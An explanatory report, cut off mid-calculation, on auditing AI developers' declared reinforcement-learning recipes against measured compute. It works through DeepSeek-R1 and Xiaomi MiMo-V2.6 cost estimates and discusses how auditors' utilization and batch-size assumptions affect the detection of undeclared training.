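# Checking Declared AI Training Recipes Against the Compute Actually Used

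## What a training-compute audit compares

A training-compute audit compares a developer's declared recipe, its account of how it trained an AI model, with the amount of computation its chips performed. The recipe gives the size of the model, the data and, if the model learned by practising tasks, the number of training steps and the number and length of its attempts. An auditor uses the recipe to calculate how much computation the training should have needed (the expected compute), and gets the amount actually performed (the measured compute) from billing records or instruments in the data centre. If the measured compute is far higher than the expected compute, one possible explanation is that the developer trained another model without declaring it.

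*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines "compute accounting" as estimating how much compute a data centre's customer has consumed. The estimates were meant to let cloud companies help a government spot large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, adds a step in which the auditor sums the declared uses and checks that they cover nearly all of the total. An audit for undeclared training needs this step because a company that also serves millions of users would have a large total anyway.

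### Tools, agents and the reason for an audit

Some proposals for regulating AI would let developers build tools but not autonomous, general-purpose agents. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for "Tool AI" in place of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Autonomy here means being able to carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Aguirre classifies a self-driving car as autonomous but narrow, and GPT-4 as general but not autonomous. Both would face lighter requirements than a system with all three properties, whose developer would need a government to approve its safety plan before training. Aguirre lists compute accounting first among the proposed measures, before compute caps and liability. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes enforceable limits on how much agency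 developers may build into a system, modeled on emission standards and nuclear-material thresholds.

Under rules like these, an inspector can test the models a developer hands over but not any it withholds, so the inspector also needs evidence of how the developer used its chips.

The training to look for is mainly agentic reinforcement learning. As *SENTINEL* (2026) describes it, a language model acts in an environment over many steps, receives feedback after each action, and learns from rewards for the final outcome or for steps along the way. Researchers have applied the method to software engineering, web browsing, device control and online shopping. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), credits it with giving models planning, tool use and memory. A developer can build a modest agent with less compute by connecting an existing model to tools without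 further training, in which case a compute audit would have no training to find.

### Pre-training and the reinforcement-learning step

A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pre-training sets these weights using a huge body of text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Because the text exists before training starts, the amount of computation is fairly easy to predict.

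Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pre-trained model, which then produces much of its own training data. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop. Each step begins with a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs, and the current model attempts every task several times. One complete attempt is called a rollout, so a batch of 100 tasks with 16 attempts each yields 1,600 rollouts. In agentic training, a rollout alternates between the model's actions and the environment's responses. For example, the model runs a command, reads the error message, edits a file and tries again.

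Scoring follows. A program may check the answer or run a set of tests, and where no such program exists a second model can act as judge. The training software then turns the scores into a signal for changing the weights. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), it compares each rollout with the others for the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

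Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the other three earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failed attempt has one of about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. The software then copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next step begins.

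If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group even though generating it used compute. *SENTINEL* notes that a method called DAPO discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of useful ones. A recipe that lists only the rollouts used in updates will therefore understate the compute.

The update is the only one of these stages that changes the model, since generating rollouts and scoring them with a judge model are both inference. Generation often takes most of the time. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step for systems in which the update waits for the rollouts to finish. In their own smaller test, the share was 49%, rising to 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning.

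These shares matter because several schemes would restrict training but not inference (running existing models). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one such draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It targets superintelligence rather than agents as such, and its chip monitoring starts by distinguishing inference from training. *The Closing Window* (2026) works from the same draft and would permit inference on existing systems on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. But in a reinforcement-learning run, most of the chips may be doing inference at any given moment, using the same software that serves a product's customers.

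In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to stand out by their tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant rate of work and limited traffic with the outside internet. This describes pre-training well, but agentic rollouts can pause while a tool runs and may call outside services. Baker and colleagues consider a simple division between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they discuss, partly because model-generated data may be a growing part of training. Rollouts differ from ordinary service in that the weights change after every update and the system must keep the token probabilities consistent with those that the update computes. An inspector with access to the software might detect these differences, but a count of chip-hours does not show them.

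### Units and two rules of thumb

Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. It is a cruder unit because it ignores how heavily the chip is used, but data centres already bill by the chip-hour, and Baker and colleagues think that electricity meters on each server's supply could help count chip-hours.

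The number of FLOP a model needs depends on its active parameters, the weights it uses to process each token. Many recent models send each token through only some of the network's blocks. Such a model might have 100 billion weights but use only 10 billion of them for any one token, and its FLOP count depends on the 10 billion.

Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the model multiplies each active parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum. Baker and colleagues use this rule to estimate the compute needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model. Reading a token, such as one from tool output, takes about the same amount of compute as generating one.

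Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes 2. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes the other 4 because it needs two calculations, each the same size as the forward pass. For each layer, one calculation finds how the error depends on the weights, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to work out the weight changes in the layer before.

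Both rules leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention uses more compute per token as the text gets longer, so the rules undercount most on the long rollouts that agents produce.

To convert FLOP to chip-hours, an auditor also needs to know what share of their maximum speed the chips achieved. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of operations the workload needed, as a share of the theoretical maximum. A chip with a maximum of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ necessary operations per second has an MFU of 40%. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also counts repeated operations. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it repeats the entire forward pass, the chip performs 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the 6 the model needed, so an MFU of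 40% corresponds to an HFU of 53%. An auditor who mistakes HFU for MFU could overestimate the amount of useful training by a third.

Low utilization is also why rollouts take so much time. If the software trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for only 2 of every 8 FLOP. But a model generates each rollout one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every round of tokens. Generating many rollouts in parallel lets them share each fetch, but the arithmetic units still spend much of their time waiting. Baker and colleagues give a utilization range of below 1% to around 90% across workloads, hardware and software.

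### The balance

With these units an auditor can write the comparison as a balance:

measured compute = pre-training + reinforcement learning + experiments + serving users + idle time + unexplained remainder

The auditor calculates the expected compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning from the declared recipe, and takes the figures for experiments, service and idle time from the developer's logs. The remainder is whatever these figures don't account for. Idle time counts only when the unit is the chip-hour, because an idle chip performs no FLOP. An audit has to count every experiment the chips ran, including failed and abandoned runs and trials that people discarded on their own judgement. Aguirre would leave those discarded trials out of a model's official training compute, which may be a sensible rule for a legal threshold.

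In a hypothetical example of the calculation, a developer owns 1,000 chips, each with a maximum of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The audit covers 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. One chip-hour at full speed would deliver 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The developer declares a model with 10 billion active parameters, pre-training on 6 trillion tokens, and a reinforcement-learning run that generated 720 billion tokens and trained on each once.

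| Item | Basis | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10 billion × 6 trillion = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, at 40% MFU | 250,000 |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | 2 × 10 billion × 720 billion = 1.44 × 10²² FLOP, at 10% MFU | 40,000 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 6 × 10 billion × 720 billion = 4.32 × 10²² FLOP, at 40% MFU | 30,000 |
| Experiments | Developer's logs | 90,000 |
| Serving users | Developer's logs | 200,000 |
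| Idle time | Developer's logs | 60,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | What is left | 50,000 |
| Measured compute | 1,000 chips × 720 hours | 720,000 |

The simple calculation for reinforcement learning omits prompts, tool output, discarded rollouts and judge models. It still reproduces the pattern in the timing studies: the updates need three times as many FLOP as the rollouts but fewer chip-hours.

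The remainder is 7% of the developer's total chip time, or about 70% of what the whole declared reinforcement-learning run used. That is enough for a second run of about 4 × 10²² FLOP with the same mixture of rollouts and updates. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, training above 10²² FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. The second run would be about four times the threshold for monitoring.

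The remainder may have an innocent explanation. The auditor assumed that pre-training ran at 40% MFU. If it actually ran at about 33%, pre-training took 300,000 chip-hours and the remainder disappears. The slack is the part of a remainder that measurement error and ordinary inefficiency could produce even when the developer is honest. The auditor has to consider the slack when choosing a tolerance, which is the size of remainder above which to raise an alarm.

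Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. Suppose the developer's engineers generated rollouts at 20% MFU, twice the rate the auditor assumed. The declared rollouts would then have taken 20,000 chip-hours, leaving the other 20,000 on that line of the table free for something else, and the remainder would not change.

### Three questions an inspector has to keep apart

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, checks that a state's declarations are correct and complete. Baker and colleagues divide these two checks further. Three of their questions matter most for an audit of training compute: whether the declared figures are true, whether the developer has declared every large use of the chips the inspector knows about, and whether there are chips the inspector does not know about.

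Compute accounting addresses the second of these. Baker and colleagues offer three methods, which differ in how they estimate the chips' work, but all depend on the declared figures being true. In the example, the developer logged 200,000 chip-hours of service to users. If 50,000 of those hours went to rollouts for an undeclared agent, the total and the remainder would be unchanged. A developer could also claim to have run the same workload more often than it did, or submit code full of calculations that its chips never performed. To detect such false declarations, Baker and colleagues suggest re-running samples of the declared work, searching for near-duplicate submissions and inspecting the code. Determining whether a truthfully declared run breaks a rule requires separate tests of the model or its data.

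Auditors cannot find unknown chips by doing calculations on known ones. To find them, Scher and colleagues rely on supply-chain records, power monitoring, inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a common data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

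A developer that intends to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. A very precise compute balance at the known data centres therefore adds little if false service logs or hidden chips are harder to detect.

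## DeepSeek-R1: predicting a run's compute from its recipe

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. It reasons at length before it answers, which it learned to do mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper released with the model, described the training method but left out several settings that determine how much compute the training used. Later that month Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, guessed the missing settings and estimated the compute. DeepSeek then published the settings in a later version of the paper, along with its own count of chip-hours. R1 is therefore a rare case where one can test a prediction from a recipe against the developer's figures.

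Epoch AI was responding to a suspicion that DeepSeek had understated its models' training costs. It began with the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1 started. DeepSeek had reported 14.8 trillion tokens, 37 billion active parameters (out of 671 billion) and 3.7 days per trillion tokens on 2,048 H800 chips, or about 2.66 million chip-hours. The H800 is a variant of Nvidia's H100 with the same maximum speed but slower links between chips. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chips must have worked at about 23% of their maximum speed. That is believable for a model that sends each token through a few of its many blocks, because the chips have to exchange a lot of data. Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

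The check worked because DeepSeek had declared every input. For the reinforcement learning it had not.

DeepSeek did that part of the training in two stages. It first trained a model called R1-Zero directly from the V3 base model, without worked solutions to imitate. To make R1, it went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and then applied another round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero is the better test because its recipe is simpler and it took most of the chip-hours.

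### The cost formula

For a run that uses GRPO, as R1-Zero's did, the calculation has four lines:

rollouts = steps × questions per step × rollouts per question

tokens = rollouts × mean length of a rollout

FLOP = tokens × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (maximum FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

Everything in the first three lines belongs to the recipe. Utilization also depends on the hardware and on how well the engineers use it.

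The number of FLOP per parameter per token depends on how many times a model processes each rollout. The usual total is 8, with 2 for generation and 6 for the update. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) uses this total and counts the prompt as part of the update. DeepSeek's mathematics prompts averaged 122 tokens, so including them makes little difference when rollouts are several thousand tokens long.

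*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds 2 for a reference model, a saved copy of the model from earlier in training, which brings the total to 10. The software runs the reference model over every rollout to measure how far the current model has drifted from it, and penalises large changes. DeepSeek also used a reference model and replaced it with the latest version every 400 steps.

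Epoch AI also used 8, but arrived at it differently, so the match is a coincidence. DeepSeek-V3 uses an unusual form of attention that saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Once about 5,000 tokens precede the one it is generating, attention takes as much compute as all the parameter multiplications. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, that happens at around 50,000 tokens. Epoch AI therefore doubled the figure for generation from 2 to 4. It then added only the 4 for the backward pass, treating generation as the forward pass of the first update. Training software normally runs the forward pass again, because the backward pass needs intermediate results that generation software doesn't keep. A fuller count for R1-Zero would be 4 for generation, 2 for the reference model and 6 for the update, or 12 in total.

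Some developers also train several times on the same rollouts. If K is the number of updates that use each rollout, Epoch AI's formula becomes

FLOP per parameter per token = 8 + 6 × (K − 1)

since each extra update needs a forward and a backward pass but no new generation. With K = 4 the sum is 26, more than three times the cost of a single update.

The same mistake about K can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on what the developer calls a step. Suppose the recipe lists 8,000 steps and each rollout is used for four updates (K = 4). If a step means generating a fresh batch of rollouts, an auditor who assumes K = 1 will underestimate the compute by a factor of 3.25. If a step means one update, there were only 2,000 batches of rollouts, and the same auditor will overestimate the compute by about 23%.

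### The January estimate

Epoch AI filled in the formula as follows.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | Charts in DeepSeek's January paper |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | Guess from an earlier DeepSeek paper |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | Guess from the same earlier paper |
| Updates per rollout | 1 | Guess from the same earlier paper |
| Mean rollout length | 4,000 tokens | Chart of length against steps |
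| Active parameters | 37 billion | Published design of DeepSeek-V3 |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 8 | Reasoning described above |

These inputs imply 524 million rollouts and 2.1 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the pre-training compute. It had no utilization figure for reinforcement learning, so it used the 23% from pre-training. At that utilization, the run would take about 490,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $1 million at $2 per chip-hour.

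Epoch AI also warned that the number of questions per step and the number of rollouts per question were the biggest sources of uncertainty. DeepSeek might well have used 512 questions per step, which would halve the result. But the second stage of reinforcement learning might have cost as much as the first. Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for everything between V3 and R1, and thought it was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

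The warning covered the right parameters but greatly understated the possible error. The earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced GRPO. It reports sampling 64 outputs for each question and states that "the training batch size is 1024". Epoch AI took the batch size to be a number of questions, which gives 65,536 rollouts per step. If it is a number of outputs, as in DeepSeek's later account of R1-Zero, each step had 16 questions and 1,024 rollouts, which is 1/64 as many rollouts.

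Epoch AI checked its result against time and price, and both seemed to fit. A rollout's tokens are generated one at a time, so 8,000 successive batches of 4,000-token rollouts take as long as generating 32 million tokens in sequence. At 50 tokens per second, about the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to its customers, that takes seven to eight days. At the rates DeepSeek charged customers for V3's output, 2 trillion tokens would have cost between $600,000 and $2.2 million.

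### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek released the cost figures in September 2025, in supplementary material to the version of its paper published in the journal Nature, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told the magazine that the risks of such systems become very hard to evaluate if developers don't share much of their process.

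| Stage | Chips and time | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | Not broken down | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The dollar figures assume a rental price and may not match what DeepSeek paid. They exclude the cost of the base model, which Scientific American puts at about $6 million. The table also omits the hours for preparatory experiments that DeepSeek mentions, which used a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. DeepSeek reported the hours in the table itself and no outsider metered the chips, so the comparison checks the estimate against DeepSeek's declaration, not against independently measured use.

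The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* also contains the missing settings. Each training step for R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 in total. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million rollouts, about a hundredth of the number in the January estimate.

Even this fuller recipe is easy to misread. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at once, split them into 16 smaller batches and trained on each batch once. The 10,400 training steps therefore needed only 650 rounds of generation. A reader who multiplies 8,192 by 10,400 gets 85 million rollouts, 16 times too many. Each rollout went through only one update, so K is 1. A reader who sets K to 16, because 16 updates followed each round, would get 98 FLOP per token from Epoch AI's formula instead of 8.

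### Recalculating the run

Only the mean length of the rollouts is uncertain, because DeepSeek published it as a curve. Epoch AI read an average of about 4,000 tokens from the January version of the curve, which covered roughly the first 8,000 steps. The maximum length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. If rollouts in the last 2,200 steps averaged 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, the mean for the whole run would be around 6,000. The table below covers a wider range of mean lengths.

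It also gives the utilization that each length implies. This comes from turning the last line of the formula round:

utilization = FLOP ÷ (chip-hours × 3,600 × maximum FLOP per second)

The H800's maximum speed depends on the number format. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists it as 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers (FP8) and 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers (BF16). DeepSeek pre-trained V3 with a mixture of formats that included FP8.

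| Mean rollout length | Tokens generated | FLOP, at 8 per parameter per token | How many times too high the January figure was | Utilization against FP8 maximum | Utilization against BF16 maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 21 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 97 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 6,000 | 32 billion | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 65 | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 53 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 39 | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The January FLOP estimate was therefore probably between 40 and 100 times too high. Even running at peak FP8 throughput for 198 hours, the 512 H800s that DeepSeek later declared could have performed only 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the estimated 6.1 × 10²³.

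The dollar estimate was much closer. It was about $1 million, while DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero cost $202,000. Compared with the cost of the whole path from V3 to R1, the estimate was 3.4 times too high.

Epoch AI's estimate came this close because two large errors partly cancelled out. With a mean length of 6,000 tokens, the estimate had 65 times too many FLOP but assumed that the chips worked about 13 times as efficiently as they did, so its chip-hours were about 5 times too high. Correcting only one error would have made the result worse. Correcting only the utilization would have given more than 6 million chip-hours, or about $13 million, while correcting only the batch size and keeping 23% utilization would have given 7,600 chip-hours, or $15,000.

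The second mistake is more worrying for an audit because an auditor with a complete and truthful recipe could make it. The auditor would expect 7,600 chip-hours, find 101,000 in the records, and be unable to explain more than 93,000 of them, even though the developer had been honest.

Neither check could have caught the wrong batch size. The predicted time of seven to eight days was close to the actual 198 hours (a little over eight days), but this prediction does not depend on the number of rollouts in a batch, because they run in parallel. The price check started from the same 2 trillion tokens as the estimate. At the higher of the two prices, 32 billion tokens would have cost only about $35,000.

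### How low utilization can be

In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning would have cost as much as its pre-training only if utilization had been as low as about 5%, which it judged unrealistic. Actual utilization was probably even lower, but the stage still cost little because it needed so few FLOP. Using the fuller count of 12 FLOP per parameter per token raises every utilization in the table by half, but the highest is still below 7%.

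DeepSeek's schedule helps explain this. The 650 rounds of generation and training took 198 hours, or about 18 minutes each. A rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second. When most of the 8,192 rollouts in a round have finished and a few long ones are still running, many of the chips are mostly idle. DeepSeek's engineers shortened the wait for the longest rollouts by drafting several tokens ahead. Their software also moved each model out of the chips' memory after its part of the round, which takes time but adds no FLOP.

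Epoch AI's researchers have since lowered their assumptions. In the main text of their March 2026 analysis, Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. In the appendix, they use a distribution whose 10th and 90th percentiles are 1% and 10%.

The choice between these utilization ranges would decide the outcome of an audit. With a mean length of 6,000 tokens, 8 FLOP per parameter per token and the BF16 maximum, R1-Zero's disclosed recipe should have needed 13,000 to 53,000 chip-hours at 5% to 20% utilization. DeepSeek reported 101,000, which is nearly twice the upper figure and would look suspicious. At 1% to 10%, the expected range is 27,000 to 266,000, and 101,000 is well within it. But if the auditor accepts anything up to 266,000, the developer could attribute another 165,000 chip-hours of hidden work to this run, which is more than DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero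 and R1 together.

An auditor can narrow the range by measuring speed instead of assuming it. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) uses this method to estimate the compute for one training step of a published recipe called JustRL. The step has 256 questions with 8 rollouts each, and a maximum length of 15,360 tokens. The researchers timed a single A6000 chip generating 64 rollouts, then multiplied by 32 to get the full 2,048. The 64 rollouts took 180 seconds with one model and 277 with another, so generation for the whole step would take 1.6 chip-hours with the first model and 2.5 with the second. The second model needed 54% more chip time even though the batch size and maximum length were the same. The researchers call their results lower bounds because the timing leaves out the overhead of coordinating many chips. An inspector who ran the same test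 on the developer's own cluster could include that overhead.

Low utilization during reinforcement learning also makes its share of training smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts R1's at about 5% of total compute. Both figures are shares of chip-hours. In FLOP, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was only 0.2% to 0.5% of pre-training.

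Runs of this size have since become ordinary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that by 2026 a single experiment on training methods could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments on newer, faster chips, including one run of 100,000. A run as large as R1-Zero could go unnoticed among the experiments of a company with a research programme like that.

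### Which parameters matter most

The next table ranks the inputs by how far each one's January value was from its later value. It uses a mean length of 6,000 tokens and the FP8 maximum.

| Input | January value | Later value | Size of error | Effect on estimated chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 times | Too high |
| Utilization | 23% | About 1.7% | 13 times | Too low |
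| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 | 4 times | Too high |
| Mean rollout length | 4,000 | About 6,000 | 1.5 times | Too low |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 8 | 10 to 12 | 1.3 to 1.5 times | Too low |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 1.3 times | Too low |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 37 billion | None | None |

The order partly reflects what DeepSeek had already published. Active parameters come last only because the company had disclosed them. An auditor who knew only V3's total of 671 billion parameters would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 18. The number of updates per rollout caused no error because the guess of one was correct.

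Mean length could easily have ranked higher. Developers often publish the maximum length, which is a software setting, but they have to record the mean during the run. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, gives both figures for two projects. Light-R1 allowed 24,000 tokens and its rollouts settled at about 9,000, while DAPO allowed 16,000 and settled at about 5,000. An auditor who used the maximum would overestimate the tokens about threefold in both cases, and eightfold for the first 8,000 steps of R1-Zero.

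A sample from early in the run would instead underestimate the average length, since rollouts tend to get longer as training goes on. In experiments for *Ring-Zero* (2026), a reinforcement-learning project with a trillion-parameter model, length kept growing unless the researchers controlled it. Raising the maximum from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but brought little extra reward. An auditor therefore needs the average length for each part of the run.

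A declaration that lets someone else repeat the calculation would have to contain:

- the active parameters of the trained model, and of any reference or judge model that processes the rollouts;
- the number of rounds of generation and the number of updates, as separate figures;
- the number of questions in each round and of rollouts per question, with a statement of which one "batch size" refers to;
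- the number of rollouts that the developer generated but did not train on;
- the mean length of rollouts over the course of the run, including any text the model read from tools;
- the number of updates that used each rollout;
- the type and number of chips, the number format, and the hours spent on generation and on updates.

To calculate the FLOP, the auditor needs only each model's parameter count, the total tokens it generated, and the total tokens it processed in other ways. The separate settings let the auditor check those totals. For example, the January estimate implied that R1-Zero had worked through 8.2 million questions. DeepSeek later listed about 80,000 reasoning questions in its training data, so the model would have had to go through the whole set about a hundred times. If DeepSeek had published the 80,000 figure by January, it would have immediately cast doubt on the guessed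 batch size.

The same check reveals a smaller discrepancy in DeepSeek's figures. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps make about 333,000 questions. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which would mean the dataset has about 208,000 questions, not 80,000. The compute estimate doesn't depend on which figure is right, because the steps and the batch size determine the number of rollouts. But an inspector would want DeepSeek to explain the difference before relying on the rest of the declaration.

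## MiMo-V2.6: where an agentic training run spends its compute

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems with short statements and checkable answers. In agentic training the model also works with tools, and much of what the chips do never appears in the recipe. MiMo-V2.6 is a good case for finding out how much, because the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published both the recipe and the cost of its reinforcement learning. Xiaomi released this family of models, whose two main members are Pro and the smaller Flash, on September 21, 2026.

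Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), gives the settings and breaks down the cost by stage. Xiaomi also streamed the training live on a public dashboard, which showed rollout counts, step timing and running costs from the training software's logs, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026). As with R1, these are the developer's own figures.

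### The recipe and the bill

At each step, the model attempts each of 1,568 tasks 16 times, which makes 25,088 rollouts. About two-thirds of the tasks are coding, and the rest include visual design, office work and reproducing known security bugs. A rollout averages 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, presumably including text the model reads from its tools, which is around twenty times as long as R1-Zero's rollouts.

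| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.02 trillion | 310 billion |
| Active parameters | 42 billion | 15 billion |
| Rollouts per step | 25,088 | 25,088 |
| Training tokens per step | 2.7 to 3.7 billion | 2.7 to 3.7 billion |
| Steps | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of reinforcement learning | $2.62 million | $0.85 million |
| DeepSWE score before and after | 58.4, 72.6 | 48.7, 65.7 |

DeepSWE is a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks that Xiaomi did not use for training.

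Xiaomi's report charts 30 steps, which could have been part of a longer run. 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, confirms that each model completed 30 steps, in under six days. The article also gives the more exact costs in the table, which agree with the $2.6 million and $0.9 million in Xiaomi's report. Its total of about 750,000 rollouts matches 30 steps of one model.

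The early token counts per step, however, fall below the range that Xiaomi later published. An earlier article on the same site, 凤凰网's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), records the dashboard's figures from September 17. Pro had then completed about 12 steps, with 25.1 billion tokens and a cost of $806,349. Flash was at step 17, with 40.5 billion tokens and a cost of $354,499. That is about 2.1 billion tokens per step for Pro and 2.4 billion for Flash.

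Longer rollouts later in the run would explain the gap. If the cost per token stayed constant, Pro's final bill corresponds to 82 billion tokens, or 2.7 billion per step, and Flash's to 97 billion, or 3.2 billion per step. Both averages fall within the published range. An auditor who had multiplied Pro's mid-run rate by 30 would have undercounted its tokens by about 23%.

At the time of the snapshot, Flash had already reached 60.8 on DeepSWE, gaining 12 of its eventual 17 points for 42% of the money. Scores on this benchmark fluctuate between checkpoints, but a developer hiding a run could evidently stop well before step 30 and keep most of the gain.

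The bill covers only the reinforcement learning, not pre-training, task preparation, or a later stage in which Xiaomi merged the skills of several specialised models into the released one. To check its coding tasks, Xiaomi had an agent attempt each one four times and a second agent review all four attempts. For comparison, Xiaomi also trained Pro for at least 20 steps without one of its stabilising measures. If that run used the full batch, it would have cost about $1.3 million at the per-step price of Pro's early training.

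### From dollars to utilization

The R1-Zero estimate used 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. At the same rate, Pro's 81 to 111 billion tokens required 2.7 × 10²² to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. This is three to four times the R1-Zero estimate, although Pro used a seventh as many rollouts.

Converting the bill to chip-hours is harder because Xiaomi's report gives neither the type of chip nor an hourly price. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, Pro's bill comes to 1.31 million chip-hours. If the chips were as fast as H800s, they ran at 0.6% to 0.8% of their peak BF16 speed.

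The rate of $2 per chip-hour may be wrong. The dashboard showed the two runs together costing about $30,900 an hour, which at $2 would mean more than 15,000 chips. 凤凰网 mentions 4,000, while Xiaomi's report says only "thousands of GPUs". If the two runs shared 4,000 chips for the full six days, they used 576,000 chip-hours at about $6 each. The table divides these hours between the models in proportion to cost.

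| Assumption | Pro's chip-hours | Pro's utilization | Flash's chip-hours | Flash's utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 per chip-hour | 1,310,000 | 0.6% to 0.8% | 425,000 | 0.6% to 0.9% |
| 4,000 chips for six days | 435,000 | 1.8% to 2.4% | 141,000 | 1.9% to 2.7% |

A chip that costs $6 an hour may also be faster. If its maximum speed were twice the H800's, utilization in the second row would fall back to around 1%. So utilization is probably between 0.6% and 3%, and nobody outside Xiaomi can narrow that range much without knowing which chip it used.

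The two rows could lead an auditor to different conclusions. At 1% to 10% utilization, Epoch AI's lower range, Pro's recipe should have taken between 76,000 and 1.05 million chip-hours. The estimate from 4,000 chips is well within this range, but the estimate from a $2 price exceeds it by 260,000 chip-hours. Whether Xiaomi looks suspicious would depend on a rental price, which is a good reason to collect chip-hours directly.

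### Attention over long rollouts

Some of the missing work is arithmetic that the figure of 8 doesn't include. Attention is the largest omitted item that can be calculated from Xiaomi's published design.

Only 10 of Pro's 70 layers relate a token to everything before it. The other 60 cover just the previous 128 tokens, and their attention costs almost nothing by comparison. Each of the 10 global layers has 128 attention heads, and for every earlier token each head multiplies and adds 192 pairs of numbers to find the match and another 128 to combine the results:

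2 × 128 × (192 + 128) = 81,920 FLOP per earlier token per layer

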